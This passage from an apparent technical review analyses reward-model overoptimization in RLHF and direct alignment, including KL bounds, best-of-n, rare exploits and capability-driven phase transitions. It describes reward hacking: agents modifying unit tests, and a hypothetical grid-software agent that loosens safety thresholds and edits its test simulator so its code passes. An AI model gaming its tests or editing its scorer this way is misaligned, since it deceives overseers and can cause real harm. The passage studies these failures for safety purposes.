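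Zhu and colleagues propose updating the labels during training by replacing each label, after every pass, with a weighted average of that label and the reward model's prediction. For pairs with many comparisons, the rewards fit the data before the labels change much, but the labels for rare pairs move towards even odds first, which keeps the learned rewards close together.

The researchers tested this explanation on a 125-million-parameter language model, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. PPO caused overoptimization within a few thousand steps with standard reward models, but the gold reward kept rising with the updated labels. This supports the explanation, but softer labels could also help for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that bias may contribute as well as random variation in the data.

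The theory also treats each answer separately, while a neural reward model generalizes from one answer to another. The theory therefore can't explain why larger proxies trained on the same comparisons overoptimized less in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments also didn't show harm from repeated training. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons led to the same gold reward as one pass, although the reward models were barely better than chance with so little data.

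### Similar curves without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on comparisons without first training a reward model. They use the tilting formula in reverse, to compute a reward from the policy. If a policy is the exact optimum for some reward, that reward equals 1/λ times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Training adjusts the policy until this implicit reward predicts which answers people preferred.

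Rafailov and colleagues tested three such algorithms, including the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO), at seven penalty strengths. They trained language models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, it often peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

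The logarithmic formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted them about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results therefore support using d as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas is better.

Models with a fixed proxy don't explain this curve. By definition, the policy is always the exact tilted optimum for its own implicit reward, but that reward changes during training and differs between penalty strengths, so no single calibration curve applies.

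Rafailov and colleagues instead blame the small number of comparisons relative to the number of possible answers. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so if those two are equally likely, the loss is just as low when the policy almost always chooses C as when it never does. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. This shows how training can favour untested answers, but it doesn't predict when the win rate will peak.

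The smallest language model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the language model's size mattered little. The results are compatible because, in direct alignment, the language model also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger model may improve the proxy as well as the policy.

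## Which assumptions make the divergence gradual, and which allow a sudden break?

If very bad outputs are rare enough under the base policy, optimizing a proxy cannot lower the true reward far without a matching rise in KL divergence. This limit disappears when the true reward has a heavy lower tail. Even when it holds, it only restricts how far the true reward can move from its starting point, so the reward can still fall steeply along the way.

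### A speed limit set by KL divergence

The earlier ceiling on gains, σ√(2 KL), also limits losses. The proof is the same, except that the function f is now t times the amount by which an output's true reward falls short of the base policy's average. The true reward need not be normal, only sub-Gaussian with scale σ. This means that the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, positive or negative, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

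|change in average true reward| ≤ σ√(2 KL).

This argument doesn't involve the proxy, so the limit holds however badly the proxy errs. A policy 0.01 nats from the base policy can gain or lose at most 0.14σ of true reward, and one within 0.5 nats at most σ. The limit applies to any bounded true reward, with σ equal to half its range. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy within 0.02 nats can lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy.

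Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. For example, 0.1 nats is enough to raise the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to about 8%. The speed limit caps the damage from such a change at about 0.45σ.

At larger distances, the limit barely constrains the curve. At 10 nats, the true reward can be up to 4.5σ above or below its starting point, so the limit alone permits a curve that climbs for 10 nats and then collapses.

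### When the worst outcomes have a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy-tailed proxy rewards also applies to the negative of the true reward. So if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, a policy can be arbitrarily close to the base policy and still have an arbitrarily low average true reward.

Suppose the base policy's losses exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so the average loss is 2. A new policy that makes losses above one million occur once in 10,000 runs instead of once in a trillion can have a KL divergence of only about 0.0017 nats from the base policy, but its average loss is about 202.

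Light tails rule this out. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, a limited KL divergence can change its average by only a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This limit can still be much looser than the one for sub-Gaussian quantities. If losses follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats can raise the average loss by 12.6, compared with 4.5 for normally distributed losses with the same standard deviation.

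A heavy lower tail makes disaster possible at low KL divergence, but optimization causes it only if the proxy favours the disastrous outputs. Experiments with a gold reward model are poorly suited to finding this problem because the gold scores have a limited range. An agent that can delete a company's records might cause losses far outside that range.

### How best-of-n smooths a cliff

Suppose a proxy works well except that the top fraction δ of outputs by proxy score is worthless. Its calibration curve drops abruptly at quantile 1 − δ. Best-of-n avoids the worthless outputs only if all n draws fall below that quantile, which has probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. For this probability to drop from 0.9 to 0.1, n must increase by a factor of log 0.1/log 0.9, or about 22. This increase adds about 3 nats of KL divergence, whatever the value of δ.

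For example, let the average true reward equal the quantile u up to u = 0.999 and zero above it. Under best-of-n, the true reward is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹.

The curve peaks at 0.94 for n = 31 and is still 0.89 at n = 105. It falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000 and 0.10 at n = 2,300. The proxy fails all at once, but someone who saw only this smooth curve might conclude that the proxy gets gradually worse at high scores.

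Best-of-n smooths every calibration curve in this way. Let u be the winner's quantile and let x = −n log u, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If n is treated as continuous, the slope of the true reward against log n is the average of Q(u) × (1 − x), where Q is the calibration curve. Because 1 − x averages zero, the slope is steepest when Q takes its highest value wherever 1 − x is positive and its lowest value elsewhere, or the reverse. The positive part of 1 − x averages 1/e, so a bounded true reward can change by at most 1/e (about 37%) of its range for each unit increase in log n. For large n, the same limit applies per nat of KL divergence.

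Unlike the KL speed limit, this limits steepness. But it depends on how best-of-n selects outputs, and exponential tilting has no such limit.

### A rare exploit under tilting

In a made-up example, a base policy's ordinary outputs have proxy scores that follow a standard normal distribution, and their true reward equals their proxy score. The policy also has one exploit, with a proxy score of 12, a true reward of −3 and a base probability of exp(−20), or about two in a billion.

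Tilting multiplies the total weight of the ordinary outputs by exp(λ²/2) and the weight of the exploit by exp(12λ). The log odds of the exploit are therefore 12λ − 20 − λ²/2.

| λ | Exploit's share | Average proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.02% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.59 | 10% | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 1.80 | 50% | 6.9 | −0.6 | 10.1 |
| 2.02 | 90% | 11.0 | −2.5 | 17.9 |

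The exploit's share rises from 10% to 90% as λ increases by 0.43. Lowering the KL penalty's weight, 1/λ, from 0.63 to 0.50 would reduce true reward by 3.6 points. The same loss is spread over 15 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.24 points per nat.

The change is sharp in λ because the exploit scores about 10 points above the average ordinary output at this stage, so each unit of λ adds about 10 to the exploit's log odds. Raising its probability from 10% to 90% takes an increase of 4.4 in log odds, so λ only has to rise by about 0.4. The change is spread widely in KL divergence because, by the earlier slope formulas, KL rises by λ times any small increase in the average proxy reward. Here the average proxy reward rises by 8.4 while λ stays near 1.8, so KL rises by about 15.

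Best-of-n would pick the exploit 10% of the time at n = 51 million and 90% of the time at n = 1.1 billion. Between these two points, which are only about 3 nats apart, the true reward falls from roughly 4.7 to −2.1. So the fall comes later under best-of-n than under tilting, but it is about ten times steeper per nat.

In this example, developers can use the proxy reward as a warning, because it jumps along with the exploit's share. They could also measure the KL divergence between successive policies. If they raise λ in steps of 0.1, each step moves the policy by about 0.005 nats near λ = 1 but by about 0.13 nats near λ = 1.8.

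### A near-tie at the top

The axes can also swap roles. Suppose 99.9% of base-policy outputs have proxy and true rewards of zero. Another 0.075% are good, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 1. The remaining 0.025% are bad, with a proxy reward of 10.01 and a true reward of −1.

By λ = 2, almost all outputs are either good or bad, still with about three good outputs for every bad one. The true reward is 0.49 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. Further tilting slowly increases the share of bad outputs because they score very slightly higher. At λ = 110, good and bad outputs are equally common and the true reward is zero. At λ = 220, the true reward is −0.5.

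By then the KL divergence has risen only to 7.5 nats. The true reward has fallen by one point over about half a nat, while λ has grown more than a hundredfold. The average proxy reward has risen only from 10.0025 to 10.0075, so watching it would give almost no warning of the drop.

Both examples satisfy the speed limit, which applies between any two policies as long as σ describes the true reward under the first one. At λ = 2, the true reward is still split between 1 and −1, so σ is about 1 and a further 0.14 nats of KL could lower the true reward by up to 0.53. The actual drop over that distance is 0.49. The true reward can therefore fall steeply as KL grows whenever the optimized policy still mixes very good and very bad outputs.

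### Jumps between corners of the polytope

In the geometric model, the true reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure. If two policies' occupancy measures are a distance D apart, their true rewards differ by at most D times the length of the projected true reward vector. A short step through the polytope therefore never reduces the true reward by much relative to that length.

But a small change in the penalty can change the best policy a lot. In the earlier unit square example, with proxy reward 2x + y and true reward 2x − y, suppose the base policy is at the corner (0, 0), where it always takes the second action. Developers subtract c × (x + y) from the proxy reward, a penalty proportional to how often the agent departs from the base policy. As c falls, the best value of x jumps from 0 to 1 at c = 2, and the best value of y does the same at c = 1.

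As c decreases, the policy therefore stays at (0, 0), then jumps to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The true reward jumps from 0 to 2 and then drops abruptly to 1. Training with a KL penalty would make these changes gradual, because the penalty varies smoothly with the probability of each action.

Rounding doesn't help much when a harmful plan requires many somewhat unlikely steps. If an exploit takes nine actions, each with a 10% chance under the base policy, its base probability is one in a billion, close to that of the exploit above. In an environment without randomness, KL-penalized training has the same solution as tilting the base distribution over whole sequences of actions. A plan that earns reward only at the end can then go from rare to dominant within a narrow range of λ, even though none of its steps is very unlikely.

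### Why a smooth curve can't rule out a later break

The earlier bound from Gui and colleagues, nδ times the range of the true reward, already implies that a best-of-n test says very little about failures much rarer than 1/n. Their invisible-tail lemma also gives a sharper version. If two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-n results differ by at most

(range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

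The second factor is the probability that the winner comes from the top δ, the only case in which the curves' difference affects the result. The bound is tight because, if the curves differ by the full range throughout the top δ, the results differ by that range multiplied by this probability.

Gui and colleagues conclude that no test up to a finite n can prove that the true reward will keep rising. For any calibration curve, any largest tested n and any margin of error, another curve gives the same results up to that n, within that margin, but the true reward eventually returns to its base average.

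They show how this could happen with a proxy whose errors are normal for most outputs but heavy-tailed for a small fraction η. Given the same n draws, this proxy and a fully normal one select the same output unless at least one draw has a heavy-tailed error. If the true reward is bounded, the expected true rewards under the two proxies therefore differ by at most ηn times its range. Halving η doubles the n up to which the problem can stay hidden. As n keeps growing, though, the expected true reward approaches its maximum under the fully normal proxy but returns to the base policy's average under the contaminated one.

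This problem is worse for reinforcement learning. A policy K nats from the base policy can put all its probability on a set of outputs that the base policy produces with probability exp(−K). At 20 nats, developers would need about 490 million base-policy samples to expect one such output, so a smooth best-of-n curve up to n = 60,000 would be weak evidence about that policy.

The table gives the shapes that these assumptions predict.

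| Assumption | Axis | Predicted shape |
|---|---|---|
| True reward has tails no heavier than normal | KL from the base policy | Stays within σ√(2 KL) of the start, but may fall steeply further out |
| True reward has a heavy lower tail | KL from the base policy | Any loss is possible at any KL above zero |
| Bounded true reward, best-of-n | log n | Changes by at most 37% of the range per unit |
| Rare exploit far above other scores, tilting | λ | Sudden |
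| Rare exploit far above other scores, tilting | KL from the base policy | Gradual |
| Near-tie between good and bad top outputs, tilting | λ | Gradual |
| Near-tie between good and bad top outputs, tilting | KL from the base policy | Sudden |
| Penalty proportional to departures from the base policy | Penalty strength | Jumps between corners |
| Any two policies in the polytope | Distance between occupancy measures | Gradual |
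| Failure only in the top fraction δ, best-of-n | n | The failure has little effect until n approaches 1/δ |

### Sharp drops as agents become more capable

Divergence could also be plotted against the agent's capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on flawed proxies and looked for what they call phase transitions, in which a more capable agent behaves qualitatively differently and the true reward drops sharply.

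The researchers used simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine proxies for these environments. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different measure of it, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. They then varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

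The true reward fell as size increased for five of the nine proxies. Four of these falls were phase transitions, three in traffic control and one in pandemic policy.

In one traffic task, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

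In the insulin task, the true reward fell without a phase transition. The proxy measured health risk but not cost. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. One plausible reason for the difference is that an insulin dose can rise a little at a time, while a car either merges or doesn't.

Larger agents did not always earn less true reward. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

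Pan and colleagues also varied other capabilities. With a second Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth movement, more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much like an overoptimization curve. When cars in the traffic task could choose their acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

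The sharp drops do not contradict the KL speed limit, because these curves are plotted against parameter count, not KL divergence. Each point is a separately trained agent, and agents of neighbouring sizes may have learned policies that are far apart in KL divergence or occupancy measure. The curves may also rest on few agents. The researchers labelled a related set of policies as acceptable or problematic, and after they left out ambiguous cases, it contained only 10 to 23 policies per task.

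They used those policies to test whether developers could detect harmful behaviour without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector averaged a measure of this difference over time. It ranked a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one 89% of the time on a task with a traffic bottleneck, but only 53% on the merging task with the speed proxy and 45% on the pandemic task. Guessing would give 50%.

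A detector based on the range of differences reached 88% on the pandemic task but only 57% on another traffic task, so the harmful policies were not reliably the ones whose actions differed most from trusted behaviour. This weakens the case for using distance in action probabilities as a general warning.

Gao and colleagues found no comparable break when they increased the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters. The larger model even had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. But they compared only two sizes, and both models started with extensive pretraining and training on human demonstrations. Pan and colleagues' experiments show that a break can occur when a larger network finds a strategy that smaller ones miss. The two results are compatible, but we can't use either to predict where a break would occur for a new model.

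### A proxy with too few bits

A sufficiently capable agent may need a far more detailed proxy than a weak one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a proxy must contain for an agent to optimize it fully without catastrophe.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, developers choose a proxy reward before the agent learns which outcomes its environment makes possible. The agent then learns the environment and picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1 and depend only on the outcome. They call the result catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V. This threshold is no higher than the average true reward that a policy could achieve if it were chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward.

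The theorem uses two other quantities. The first, ε, describes how well the agent does if it optimizes a proxy with no information about the true reward. It is the average true reward in that case plus half its standard deviation. The second, p, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least

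(1/p) × KL(V‖ε)

bits of information about the true reward, where KL(V‖ε) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε.

To see why, suppose the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups and only one group turns out to be possible. Developers don't know which, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, giving each group's top outcome a 50% chance of being safe takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits for a million groups. A label stating which of two outcomes a person prefers carries at most one bit, so developers would need at least that many labels.

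Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic requirements are much larger. Describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of alternatives. This step is less convincing than the theorem, which concerns the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. That can take far fewer bits than describing one completely. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long each description is.

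The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the true reward of another. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells and giving every outcome in a cell the same true reward. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome, but they assume that all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable in any given environment. If "the power grid keeps running" formed one cell and a capable agent could almost always achieve it, p would be near 1 and the required information could be small.

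Their result for limited optimization is more encouraging. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with no more than that much information can improve on the uninformed policy if optimization is weak enough. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The covariance formula for tilting explains why a small λ helps, since a proxy with even a little information can have a positive covariance with the true reward across those policies.

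Together, the theorems describe a true reward that can rise under weak optimization and end in catastrophe under full optimization, but they don't determine whether the fall in between is gradual or sudden. The guarantee does weaken gradually as information increases. In the example with one safe outcome in 1,000, 1 bit per group allows an average true reward of up to about 0.17, and 4 bits allow up to 0.5.

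### Policies that can manipulate the proxy

Marklund and colleagues illustrate catastrophe with a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes.

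This is adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to show it, and warned that it might break the trends they found. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents modifying unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results.

Greater capability could cause a break even if the proxy stays fixed. In the example with the rare exploit, suppose developers judge λ = 1.3 safe because the exploit's share is only 0.5%. If a more capable base model produces the same exploit with probability exp(−15) instead of exp(−20), the share at λ = 1.3 rises to 44%. If the probability is exp(−10), about one in 22,000, the share rises to 99%. A penalty that was safe for one model can therefore fail on a more capable one, even though the exploit is still rare in ordinary samples.

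If an agent edits its scorer, the score of an output depends on what the agent has done to the scorer, so the calibration curve measured under the base policy and the formulas built on it no longer predict the result. The KL speed limit still holds, because its proof does not involve the proxy. But it protects against manipulation only if the KL divergence is measured over everything the agent does and the distribution of bad outcomes under the base policy has a light enough tail.
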